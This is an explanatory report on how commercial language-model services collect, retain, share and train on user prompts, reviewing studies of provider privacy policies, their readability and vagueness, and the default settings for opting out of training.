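# How commercial language-model services handle user data: what studies of their terms, retention and data flows have found

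## How a prompt travels through a commercial service, and how outsiders study it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write text. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies sell access to such models. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They are also built into office software, and programmers reach them through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send text to another company's model. The models mostly run on servers that these companies own or rent, so whatever a user sends, whether typed text, a file, a photograph or speech, has to leave the user's device. This input is usually called the prompt, and the company that runs the service and receives it is the provider.

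People put things into prompts that they would hesitate to tell a colleague. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, mentions medical concerns, family disputes and draft legal strategies. Staff at universities, hospitals and law firms may also paste in other people's essays, records and case files. What happens to this data depends partly on engineering and partly on contracts and law, and most of the processing takes place on machines that outsiders cannot inspect.

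### From the keyboard to the provider and back

Suppose that someone with a free chatbot account opens the website, attaches a letter from a hospital and asks what it means.

The browser sends the question and the letter, along with other details, over an encrypted connection. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the user's internet address, browser type and settings, the date and time of the request, device identifiers and a general location worked out from the internet address. Chat data consists of prompts, replies and records of this kind. The web page may also contain trackers, pieces of code that report a visitor's activity to an analytics or advertising company, usually straight from the browser and separately from the chat.

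Encryption protects a prompt from eavesdroppers in transit, but the provider can still read it because the model needs readable text. Sometimes another company decrypts the prompt before it reaches the provider. For API requests that have to stay within the US or Europe, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt the traffic.

The provider's software checks the account and often filters the prompt for harmful requests or personal data. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) describes filters that range from short scripts to complete language models. The Support Pool of Experts wrote this guide for the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's privacy regulators coordinate.

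Then the software assembles the text that the model will work on, which is usually much longer than the question. It can contain the provider's standing instructions, the hospital letter, the earlier turns of the conversation, and facts about the user that the service has kept from older chats, a feature called memory. The software has to include the earlier turns because the model has no record of them. The models that Microsoft hosts in its Azure cloud are stateless, meaning they store neither prompts nor replies. A remark typed on Monday can therefore go through the whole system again on Thursday, when the user returns to the same conversation.

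The software may also search the web or a collection of documents and add the passages it finds to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If another company runs the search service, that company receives part of the user's question. OpenAI warns developers that data sent to another company's tool is subject to that company's retention rules.

The model now computes a reply piece by piece. Answering does not change the model. A prompt can alter a model only if the provider separately decides to copy it into a training dataset later and train again. On its API, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machines that computed them, to avoid repeating the calculation when another request begins with the same text. The reply may pass through a second set of filters before it appears on the screen.

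By then the provider has often stored the exchange in more than one place. The user knows about the copy in the chat history, but another may be in a safety log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. These logs may hold prompts, replies and the output of automatic classifiers. In Microsoft's system for Azure, software looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of exchanges for AI models to review, and Microsoft employees read flagged material where necessary. Each copy can have its own retention period, the time the provider keeps data before deleting it, so the copies of one chat may be deleted at different times.

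Some options leave fewer records. A temporary chat, which some companies call private or incognito, stays out of the history and is not used for training, although the provider generally still keeps it for a short time. Under zero data retention, an arrangement for approved business customers, the provider does not store prompts and replies after answering, with stated exceptions. OpenAI, for example, retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check them.

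The provider may keep the hospital letter even longer and add the conversation to its training data, perhaps after de-identification, the removal of names and other identifiers. Staff or contractors may read it to judge the quality of the reply or to investigate abuse, a practice known as human review. Vendors such as cloud hosts and customer-support firms may handle it on the provider's behalf. OpenAI's US policy also provides for personalised advertising on its Free and Go plans, disclosure to government authorities, and the transfer of user data to another company in a merger or bankruptcy. A legal hold, the duty to preserve records for a lawsuit, overrides normal deletion.

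### One model, several sets of rules

How a service stores, reviews and reuses user data depends much more on the software around the model and the customer's agreement than on the model itself, so the same model can come with quite different data rules.

The free account in the example is a consumer service, which an individual signs up for under standard terms and the provider's public privacy policy. A consumer service can also charge a monthly fee, and Christakis counts ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscriptions as consumer plans. A business service is a plan for organisations, with a contract that has its own data terms. OpenAI (2026) puts ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, the ChatGPT versions for healthcare and teachers, and the API in this group. By default, it does not train its models on these customers' data. Its public privacy policy does not cover content that it processes for them.

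When an app uses a language model through an API, the person typing may never see the model provider's name. If someone writes in a tutoring app, for example, the app's maker passes the text to the provider, and the two companies handle it under separate terms. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives the examples of Grammarly and Adobe Acrobat, which many people used for years before the programs added AI features.

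The rules differ partly because of bargaining power and partly because of law. A hospital that sends patient notes to a supplier owes duties to the patients, so it has to ask for limits on what the supplier does with the notes. An individual who clicks "accept" cannot negotiate the terms. The rules can also depend on payment rather than on whether the user is an individual or an organisation. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google undertook not to use paying developers' prompts to improve its products, but it could use prompts from the unpaid tier for that purpose, and human reviewers could read them. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the paid terms also covered the free services.

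Which company operates the model also matters. When an organisation buys an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft hosts the model and OpenAI does not receive the prompts. If the organisation chooses Anthropic's Claude in the same Azure service, the computing still takes place in Azure, but Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the model and acts as the "data processor".

### Controllers, processors and the rules that bind them

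The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The provider of a consumer service is normally the controller. For example, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the controller for people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. In a business service, the customer is usually the controller and the provider is the processor. Anthropic applies this arrangement to what a customer's staff submit to Claude's Team and Enterprise plans.

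Whether a provider is a controller or a processor depends on what it does with the data, not on the label in its contract. According to the EDPB Support Pool of Experts guide, a provider that keeps prompts for retraining or analytics beyond the customer's instructions is a controller for that use, and perhaps a joint controller with the customer. The guide also questions whether a provider that owns a hosted model can easily remain a pure processor. This position is stricter than the one in providers' own contracts, but it has no official standing, because outside contractors wrote the guide and their views are not necessarily the Board's.

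The GDPR requires a controller to have a legal basis for each use of personal data and to give people a notice covering the purposes, the recipients and the retention period. Different uses of the same prompt can have different legal bases. Under its European policy, OpenAI relies on its contract with the user for answering the question, on the user's consent for personalised advertising, and on "legitimate interests" for training models. The legitimate interests basis lets a company use data without consent unless the individual's interests outweigh its own, and it gives the individual a right to object. Health information, like the contents of the hospital letter, needs a further justification.

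Several other GDPR rules apply to chat data. Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for stated purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways, which raises the legal question of whether training on a prompt is compatible with collecting it to answer the user. Data minimisation means handling only the data that the purpose requires. People can ask a controller to delete their data, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. A controller that hires a processor must sign a contract with it, commonly called a data processing agreement. The contract binds the processor to the controller's instructions, requires it to delete or return the data when the service ends, and lets it bring in another company, called a subprocessor, only with the controller's authorisation.

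The United States has no general federal privacy law, and researchers there often measure companies against the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since 2020. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the country's most comprehensive privacy law. The CCPA does not forbid companies from collecting personal data, but it gives Californians the right to know what a company has collected, to correct or delete it, to opt out of its sale or sharing, to limit the use of sensitive information, and to receive equal treatment when they use these rights. Companies must publish the categories of personal information they collected in the previous twelve months, with the sources, the purposes and the third parties that received it. The law also requires that use be proportionate to the purpose and that contracts restrict what suppliers do with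 the data.

### How outsiders find out

A company may reserve a right that it never uses, and it may do things that its documents describe vaguely or leave out. Researchers study these services with several methods, which they use to answer different questions.

The most common method is to read the companies' documents. Researchers gather a company's privacy policy, along with help pages and addenda that contain data rules missing from it. They draw up a list of categories, such as training, retention and sharing, and mark every passage that belongs under each, which social scientists call coding. King and colleagues coded 28 documents from six American companies this way. They started with each main policy, followed its links, and opened chatbot accounts to collect the documents shown during sign-up and in the settings. A second team member reviewed each person's coding, and the team did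 not use language models because it did not trust their accuracy.

Coding a company's policies gives good evidence of what the company permits itself to do, but much weaker evidence of what it does. The policies have legal weight because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, can hold companies to their published practices. But a company that writes "We may use your content" could use all of it or none. It is also unclear what a company does when its policy omits a practice, and King and colleagues had to enter "not specified" where a policy did not address a practice or did so unclearly. Policies also change often, so the coding describes them only at the time they were collected, in this case mostly May 2025.

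Other researchers look at the product as well as the documents. Christakis compared five consumer chatbots, examining their policies and help pages alongside the warnings, switches and settings screens that users see. He collected the material between 1 and 23 February 2026. This approach catches details that a policy may not mention, such as whether a setting is on or off by default in a new account. He reported gaps and contradictions as findings rather than trying to resolve them, and he does not claim to audit what happens inside the companies. A switch set to "off" shows only what the provider reports about its own servers. The same is true of business products. An Azure customer with permission to turn off storage for abuse monitoring can check that an attribute named "ContentLogging" reads "false", but Microsoft's system reports that value.

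Network traffic analysis lets researchers check what a service sends without relying on the provider's account. The researcher uses the service on a computer or phone set up to record and decode everything the browser or app sends, and to whom. Typing an unusual phrase into the chat and then searching the recording for it is a simple way to find out whether an advertising company was sent the words of a prompt or only the address and title of the page. The result is direct evidence of what the service did in that session, and other people can repeat the test. Each test covers one version of the service, in one country, with one set of cookie choices, and some apps' traffic is hard to decode. The recording doesn't show whether the provider forwards data from its own servers to a vendor, how long it stores the data, or whether it trains on it. Nor does it show what the advertising company did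 with the data it received.

Outsiders mostly depend on courts and regulators to learn what happens on a company's servers. In a lawsuit, a court can order the company to hand over internal records or explain under oath how it stores and deletes chats. A data-protection authority can require documents and written replies during an investigation, and may publish a decision with its findings. This material is the closest outsiders get to seeing how a service works internally, but it covers only the company, period and questions at issue in that case. Courts seal parts of it, regulators redact parts, and it often appears long after the practices it describes. It also varies in strength as evidence. A plaintiff's complaint is an accusation, an engineer's sworn declaration is testimony from an interested party, and a regulator's finding may still be open to appeal.

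## What the privacy policies say and how hard they are to read

The privacy policy is usually a consumer's main source of information about what a provider does with their chats. The GDPR and the CCPA leave companies a lot of freedom in how they word these policies. King and colleagues compared the privacy documents of six American companies at one point in time. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies and included older versions of their policies, to find out how the texts had changed and how easy they were to read.

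### Collecting the policies and finding the edits

The team started from 19 companies that often appear in benchmark papers, market reports and technology articles. It dropped those without wide international use and those whose privacy documents were not in English in August 2025. Eleven companies in five countries remained: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel. The team found old versions of the companies' documents in the Wayback Machine, an archive of dated copies of web pages. It collected 74 historical versions of privacy policies, 22 of them from OpenAI and only one from ByteDance, and 115 supplementary documents such as help articles, addenda and extra terms.

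The 74 versions come from nine of the eleven companies. Google and Meta each have a single policy for all their products, and Tao and colleagues left those two policies out because much of the text has nothing to do with chatbots. They collected only the two companies' supplementary documents on AI. This makes the comparison cleaner, but Google's general policy still applies to people who use Gemini. Incogni, which sells a service that removes people's details from data brokers' files, complains in its *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026) that the broad policies of Google, Meta and Microsoft permit extensive data collection without making clear how much of it applies to someone who only uses the chatbot. Tao and colleagues' figures therefore leave out some of the hardest documents that chatbot users face.

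To find the edits, the researchers' software split each version into sentences and compared them with the sentences of the next version. It ignored identical sentences, then paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar unused sentence in the new version and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. It recorded a modification if the score was above 0.5 and a deletion otherwise. It recorded any leftover new sentences as additions. This produced 3,463 edits, which two of the researchers sorted by hand into categories such as data collection, retention and model training. They chose the same category for 92.8% of the edits, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92. The researchers note that most edits were additions and often came in groups, which made them easier to sort.

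The number of edits is a poor measure of how much they matter. OpenAI restricted what its processors could do with personal information by adding the word "only" to a sentence about storing it, and the method counts this as one edit, the same as a minor rewording. If a company moves a sentence unchanged from its policy to a help page, the software records a deletion, even though the company's practice may not have changed.

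### Length and reading time

The policies averaged 3,346 words across all versions, with company averages ranging from 2,113 words at ByteDance to 5,646 at xAI. The mean is almost the same when each company is counted once, so OpenAI's 22 versions do not distort it. Policies for general software (websites and apps not built on language models) averaged 2,178 words in March 2019, so the language-model policies were about 54% longer. The medians differ more, at 2,901 words for language-model policies and 1,522 for general software.

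The comparison is weaker than these percentages suggest, because popular services tend to write longer policies than obscure ones. Tao and colleagues also cite an average of 3,200 words for the more popular services in 2018, and the gap from that figure is less than 5%. NordVPN (2023), which sells software for private browsing, examined the policies of the 20 most visited websites in each of 19 countries and found a global average of 6,461 words, according to Tech Newsday's *NordVPN study shows how long it takes to read privacy policies*. So the language-model policies are long compared with a typical website's, but not compared with those of the biggest websites.

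The baseline is also old, and ordinary policies have probably grown longer since 2019 because the CCPA's disclosure rules took effect in 2020. Tao and colleagues chose an early baseline because policies written after 2022 may also cover AI features, and they call it a yardstick, not a control group. The choice is reasonable, but the study cannot separate the effect of language models from that of six years of new privacy law.

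NordVPN calculated reading times from its word counts at 238 words a minute. At that speed, the average policy in Tao and colleagues' collection takes about 14 minutes to read, and NordVPN's average website policy takes over 27. Cawley (2026), in *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*, published by the technology site TechRadar in September, put the leading language models' policies at more than 20 minutes, or more than 4,760 words at NordVPN's speed. This is higher than the average for Tao and colleagues' collection, possibly because policies have grown since August 2025, or because Cawley assumed a slower reading speed or included supplementary documents. Cawley's figure is only a rough indication because reading times depend on the word count and speed used. A reading time of 20 minutes would not be unusual for a large website.

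### Reading grade

To measure difficulty, Tao and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a formula that estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here is an invented sentence in the style of a privacy policy: "We may retain and use the information that you provide in conversations with this service to improve the models, protect all users and comply with applicable legal and regulatory obligations." It has 30 words and 55 syllables. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence length and syllables per word, gives it a grade of 0.39 × 30 + 11.8 × (55 ÷ 30) − 15.59 = 17.7. That is more than a year beyond the end of a four-year university degree (grade 16).

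The median language-model policy had a reading grade level of 14.77 in 2023, 15.66 in 2024 and 15.74 in 2025. The median for general software policies had already risen from 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019, before chatbots, so some of the difference is probably because the software figures are older, as with length.

The formula doesn't measure meaning. If a lawyer split the invented sentence into two sentences of 15 words each, with the same total number of syllables, its grade would drop from 17.7 to 11.9 while the information stayed the same. "We may share your data as needed" gets a grade of 2.3, so a seven-year-old could read it, but it tells an adult almost nothing. A policy can therefore get a low grade without being informative, though many readers will still struggle with one that gets a high grade.

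Incogni tested the policies of 13 chatbot platforms between 15 June and 6 July 2026 with a different formula, Dale-Chall, which counts words outside a list of familiar ones instead of counting syllables. Every policy scored at college-graduate level. Because the two formulas use different features of the text, their agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of either one. Incogni still found some policies much easier to follow than others. It rated OpenAI's the most approachable, mostly because of its extensive FAQ section, which readability formulas don't measure.

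Difficult privacy policies are common outside AI too. Tom's Guide's *87% of VPN privacy policies are too complex for the average American* tested the policies of 24 VPN providers against a grade 8 reading level, which it took as the American average, and found only three readable at that level. Long policies are not always hard to read. In NordVPN's study, Facebook and Instagram had the longest policies, at 19,434 words, but ranked among the most reader-friendly.

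### Counting hedges

A policy can be easy to read but too vague to tell readers what the company does. To measure vagueness, Tao and colleagues calculated the share of sentences that contained at least one "obfuscating" word, such as "might" or "sometimes", from a list that Shipp and Blasco had published in a 2020 study of period-tracking apps. They matched words by their stems so that different forms of a word would count.

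The share fell from 81% in 2023 to 76% in 2024 and 75% in 2025, three percentage points above the 72% for general software policies in 2021. The average number of hedging words in a policy rose from around 200 to around 300 because the policies got longer, while hedging words as a share of all words barely changed.

Sentence length also affects this measure. If one word in twenty is a hedge and hedges occur at random, a 20-word sentence has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and a 30-word sentence has a 79% chance. A company that writes longer sentences will therefore look vaguer even if it hedges no more often per word. The reading grades suggest that language-model companies use longer sentences, longer words or both.

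Stemming can cause false matches too. The algorithm the researchers used reduces "generally" and "generate" to the same stem. If "generally" is on the list, every sentence about the replies a model generates counts as vague, and such sentences are much more common in a chatbot's policy than in a shop's.

Counting hedge words from a list also does not separate harmless hedges from those that conceal a practice. In "You might receive an email asking you to confirm your address", the "might" is accurate because the email depends on what the user does. In "We might share your chats with partners", the reader can't tell whether the company shares chats at all, yet the count treats the two sentences the same. "We share data with our partners" may not be counted at all, although it leaves out who the partners are and what they get. The finding that three-quarters of sentences contain a hedge is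 therefore good evidence of a cautious legal style but weak evidence that companies hide three-quarters of what they do, and it does not show which practices are unclear.

Tao and colleagues suggest that the policies are vague because language models behave unpredictably, companies want one text that will satisfy many different laws, and products change so fast that precise statements soon become wrong. The last two reasons are plausible. The first explains less, since a company decides how long it stores chats and who receives them.

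Small edits to privacy policies have weakened what a user or regulator could hold companies to, though they do not prove that the companies changed what they do. OpenAI removed "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy, which made the statement a commitment, but later put the word back. Mistral once wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of publicly available data, and later changed this to "good practices". In May 2025, it also deleted a statement that it made "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify data before training on it.

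### How the documents change

Companies most often edited the passages about the data they collect themselves. Mistral, for example, stated that it "does not collect private or customer data" until December 2023, when it replaced this with a description of the data it collects. Companies also often edited the sections for particular groups, such as Europeans, Californians and children, and OpenAI edited these the most.

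Over time, companies moved detail out of their main policies. In February 2025, xAI put Europeans' privacy rights into a separate addendum. Mistral moved its definitions to its data processing agreement and its information about outside service providers to a web page called the Trust Center. This lets a company revise the rules for one region without changing the main policy, but users have to know that the other documents exist. Earlier research cited by Tao and colleagues found that people tend not to go beyond the first layer of a layered notice. By mid-2025 the eleven companies had 52 distinct supplementary documents. Anthropic had 27, including 24 help articles, while ByteDance and Alibaba had none.

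*Terms of (Ab)Use*, by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, counted the documents that make up each service's terms and found seven for ChatGPT, five for Copilot, three each for Claude and DeepSeek, two for Gemini and one for Mistral's chatbot, then called Le Chat. Such totals depend on which documents are included. A single document is easier to find but not always more informative. Incogni describes the policies of DeepSeek and three other Chinese chatbots as "barebones" and says they are vague about which data the companies share and why. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added tools that let people ask questions about their documents.

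Companies have also replaced the names of laws with general phrases. OpenAI renamed its section "California privacy rights" as "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced "CCPA" with "local law". Mistral replaced its references to the GDPR and the CCPA with "Applicable Data Protection Law", and xAI changed "U.S. privacy laws" to "applicable privacy laws". With a general section, a company doesn't have to rewrite its text each time another American state passes a privacy law, and the section may cover people whom a California section left out. But users have to work out for themselves which law gives them rights. Meta, however, names Illinois and Texas in its AI terms and forbids users to upload images of residents there unless they have legal authority to consent. Both states regulate the use of biometric data.

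Some companies appear to have copied parts of each other's privacy policies. Anthropic's policy of March 2023 had a clause about feedback, covering reports of wrong answers and clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons. xAI's policy of October 2024 had a very similar clause, with "Grok" in place of "Claude" and "Input" in place of "Prompt". Alibaba's clause also resembles Anthropic's. Tao and colleagues infer the copying from the overlap in wording, so they cannot rule out a common template. Shared language can help regulators compare companies, but a company that adapts a borrowed clause only partly may end up with a policy that describes another company's product.

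Tao and colleagues compared the timing of policy changes with 18 events, some of them product launches and others actions by regulators. Changes linked to products tended to appear around the time of the launch, while changes linked to regulators came later. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis and notices about training one month after Italy's regulator banned ChatGPT in March 2023. In August 2024 the Irish data-protection regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months later. American companies' policies showed no visible change in response to the US president's 2023 executive order on AI.

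Timing alone is weak evidence that an event prompted a policy change. OpenAI published 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two to three months, so almost any event will fall close to an OpenAI update. The study describes the matches as correlations. The Italian and Irish cases are more convincing because the new text addresses the issues the regulators had raised. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, tracked policy changes through the rest of 2025 for Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online services' terms. Naidu found that large companies were collecting more data for AI training, and that the extent of collection and sharing differed between jurisdictions.

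### What companies rarely disclose

Tao and colleagues extended a standard checklist for website policies with items specific to language models, such as the sources of training data, and marked which items each company's latest policy covered. They coded ten policies, because OpenAI has a separate one for Europe. Every policy covered the basics, such as what kinds of information the company collects and why. Practical details were much rarer:

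| Detail | Policies that cover it (of 10) | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of data each retention period applies to | 1 | Mistral |
| Which kinds of data each user control applies to | 1 | AI21 Labs |
| Whether collection differs for people without an account | 2 | Anthropic, Mistral |
| Which kinds of data third parties receive | 3 | xAI, Alibaba, AI21 Labs |
| Which third parties are involved | 4 | xAI, DeepSeek, Cohere, AI21 Labs |
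| Where training data comes from | 5 | Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, AI21 Labs |

The gap in the first row is the most serious one for a hospital deciding whether staff may use a chatbot. Eight of the ten policies describe a retention period in some way, but only Mistral's links it to particular kinds of data, so readers of the others cannot tell whether the same period covers an uploaded file and a login record.

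American companies' policies covered 69.0% of the items on average and Chinese companies' 59.8%. These percentages measure how many items a policy mentions, not how helpful the information is. The researchers marked the main policies, so a company may give a missing detail elsewhere. Mistral's December 2024 policy named an image-generation company and a search company that received users' prompts, but Mistral has no mark in the table for naming third parties, presumably because it moved that information to its Trust Center.

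### A survey of 500 companies

These studies cover some of the largest providers in the industry. For its AI Trustworthiness Ranking, published in August 2026, the cybersecurity news site Cybernews read the privacy policies of 500 AI companies in 36 countries. Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train* gives the main results. On training with user data, 42% of the companies wrote nothing and 21% were too vague to be informative, so 63% gave no clear answer. On retention, 9% wrote nothing and 56% gave no specific period. All of these are shares of the full 500, although Compare the Cloud describes the 42% and 21% as shares of the companies that failed the test.

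The 63% comes from a sample of 21 kinds of company, not just chatbot providers, according to Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*, and the ten best-ranked include Adobe, Salesforce and Grammarly. Many such companies buy access to another company's model, and one that trains no models may have nothing to disclose about training. Since the researchers assessed privacy policies, a company that explains its training rules only on a help page could also fall within the 63%. The counts of vague policies (21% and 56%) depend heavily on where Cybernews drew the line between clear and unclear wording. The counts of silent policies (42% and 9%) are firmer because silence is easier to check.

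The retention results do agree with those of Tao and colleagues, who also found that most companies mention retention but few give specifics. Cybernews found that larger companies explained their practices more clearly than smaller ones. This matters to institutions because their staff may sign up for tools from small companies that the legal department doesn't know about.

The overall scores in such rankings are much less useful than the counts. Cybernews ranked Google's Gemini first, as DesignRush reports, while Incogni gave it one of its worst privacy scores in the same summer. Cybernews combined data privacy with security, public perception and organisational transparency. Companies averaged 90 out of 100 on transparency, largely because basic corporate information is publicly available, according to Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies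 on Trustworthiness*. Incogni scored only privacy, on 11 criteria that its own staff chose and weighted. Its report also contradicts itself on whether Anthropic trains on Claude users' chats by default. One passage describes an opt-out that Anthropic introduced in July 2026, and another still describes the earlier opt-in.

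## Using customers' chats to train models

Incogni's two accounts of Anthropic differ on whether it uses an opt-in or an opt-out rule for training on customers' chats. An opt-in rule keeps chats out of training unless the customer agrees, while an opt-out rule lets the provider use them unless the customer objects. The rule determines the outcome for most people because few ever change a default.

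### Six American providers

King and colleagues examined which rule applies at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, and by some estimates they hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The team hand-coded 28 documents covering the companies' consumer chatbots (Nova, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot and ChatGPT). It took most of its categories from the principles in the CCPA and some from the GDPR, and added others for practices neither law specifically addresses, such as where a company gets its training data.

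King and colleagues' main finding is that all six companies they studied appear to train on chats by default, though the evidence is good for only five. OpenAI and Microsoft disclose that they may train on chats and explain how to opt out. Google and Meta also reserve the right to train on them. Anthropic switched to training by default after the researchers had collected most of the documents for the study, and the researchers updated their results to include the change.

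The evidence is weakest for Amazon, which does not mention training on chats in its main privacy policy or in the policy for its cloud business. King and colleagues relied instead on a notice inside the Nova chatbot, where Amazon tells users that it may review and keep their interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". It is reasonable to conclude from this that Amazon reserves the right to train on chats, but the researchers' summary table marks Amazon "Not Specified" both for training by default and for a way to opt out.

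When a company says it may use chats in some way, King and colleagues also take this to mean that it does. They argue that readers should assume a company uses chats in any way it does not explicitly rule out. This is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type, but it is not evidence of what a company has done.

The prose and the tables conflict on several other points in the preprint that King and colleagues released in September 2025, and the conflicts remain in the version they published that October.

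| Question | Answer in the prose | Answer in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Does Amazon train on chats by default? | Yes | Not Specified |
| Does Google offer a way to opt out? | No clear route | Yes |
| Who may train on uploaded files? | Amazon, Google, OpenAI | Google, Meta |
| Who may train on uploaded images? | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Meta |
| Does Amazon allow accounts for teenagers? | Yes, from age 13 | No |
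| How many companies may train on data from their other products? | Four | Three (Google, Meta, Microsoft) |

Some of these conflicts probably arise because the table of training sources records what companies state in their policies, while the prose also draws on notices in the chatbots. Amazon's notice in Nova mentions "files or images", which would explain why the prose lists Amazon under uploaded files. The difference in sources does not explain the entry on Google and images, since King and colleagues write that Google may train on images and then mark it as explicitly ruling this out. The result on defaults is fairly solid, but the study is not a reliable source for what a particular company does with a particular kind of file.

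### Files, other products and children

Customers often upload other people's information, and those people, such as the writer of a report or a patient described in a letter, cannot turn off training in the customer's account. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Of the 601 who used them at work, 31% had loaded documents into a chatbot, and 39% had loaded material they had not created.

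King and colleagues found that, of the six companies they studied, only Microsoft explicitly excluded the contents of uploaded files from training. Microsoft and Google may train on voice data. Christakis notes that by default Google does not use recordings from Gemini Live, Gemini's spoken mode, to improve its services, but that the transcripts fall under the same general setting as typed chats.

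Companies with other large products can also train their models on data from those products. Microsoft lists Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with its advertisements as sources for AI training. Meta lists posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. King and colleagues could not tell whether a person's use of one Google product, such as Google Docs, produces training data for another, such as Gemini. As companies build AI features that use email, documents and photos together, it gets harder to say why a company collected the data, and the principle of purpose limitation depends on knowing this.

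King and colleagues report that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google is the only one of the four that describes doing so, and it trains on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in. According to the paper's text, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accept users from 13 and do not describe any separate treatment for teenagers, so King and colleagues infer that these companies probably train on teenagers' chats as they do on adults'. The inference is plausible for Meta and OpenAI, but for Amazon it conflicts with the paper's own table. If the table is correct, only three companies appear to train on children's chats.

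The two companies outside the count also have gaps in how they exclude minors. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training, but it is unclear whether it trains on the chats of teenagers who use Copilot without signing in. Anthropic does not accept anyone under 18 but does not check ages at sign-up, so a 15-year-old who gives a false age falls under the adult rules. King and colleagues say companies should never include children's chats in training by default, because children cannot legally consent.

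### Removing personal details before training

A company can reduce the harm of training on chats by removing personal details first. Microsoft, which is the most specific about this, removes names, phone numbers, device and account identifiers, street and email addresses, and sensitive personal data before training. It also strips metadata from images and blurs faces. OpenAI and Anthropic write only that they "may" de-identify personal data, which commits them to very little. King and colleagues found no statement from Amazon, Google or Meta that they de-identify personal data before training on it, though these companies may do so and describe it elsewhere, such as in a new model's technical report.

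Anthropic also trains its models not to repeat personal data they may have learned. This protects people against leaks in the chatbot's replies, but the data has still been used in training.

Removing identifiers works much better on a form than on a conversation. A form has a separate field for the name, which software can clear. In a chat, someone may write that she is the only midwife on a small island and that her husband has just lost his job at the school. A filter that looks for names and phone numbers would find nothing, yet her neighbours would recognise her. King and colleagues give the example of a conversation that may reveal not only that someone is HIV-positive, which is already sensitive, but also that the person caught the virus by injecting drugs. They add that language models can infer personal details a user never stated.

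### Five chatbots in February 2026

Christakis compared five chatbots on whether training on users' chats is on by default, how a user turns it off, and what the user loses by doing so. Three of them (ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) are also in the Stanford study by King and colleagues. The other two are xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The comparison reflects the settings on 23 February 2026.

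| Service | Training on by default? | How to opt out | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use OpenAI's privacy portal | Nothing; the chat history stays |
| Gemini | Generally yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Saved chats and, outside the European Economic Area and the UK, features that rely on them |
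| Claude | Yes, on the Free, Pro and Max plans | Turn off "Help Improve Claude" | No features |
| Grok | Yes | Change a privacy setting on X, or a separate one in the standalone Grok service | Nothing stated; Grok still works |
| DeepSeek | Unclear; the company reserves the right to train | DeepSeek mentions an opt-out but does not clearly describe where to find it | Unclear |

The last column shows the biggest practical difference. A ChatGPT user can turn off training and still return to last month's conversations, but a Gemini user cannot, because Google uses one setting both to save chats and to permit training on them. Someone using Gemini for a long project or to track an illness therefore has a strong reason to leave training on. Christakis recommends that providers separate the two choices, and OpenAI's setting shows that this is feasible.

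*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an early interview study of ChatGPT users, found that all but five participants were unaware of the privacy controls. OpenAI offered two ways to opt out of training at the time, and people who wanted to keep their chat history had to fill in a form linked from an FAQ article. Several participants were reluctant or unwilling to opt out. Some had expected to be able to exclude a single conversation, as with a browser's private window. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI now all offer a temporary chat that works in roughly this way.

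Grok's policy is less clear than the table suggests. In January 2026 X revised its terms so that the "content" its users license to it includes their prompts and Grok's replies. The licence lets X use this content "for any purpose", including training. According to Christakis, this seems to undercut the opt-out. X might reply that the privacy setting limits how it uses the licence, but a user who reads both documents cannot be sure which one governs.

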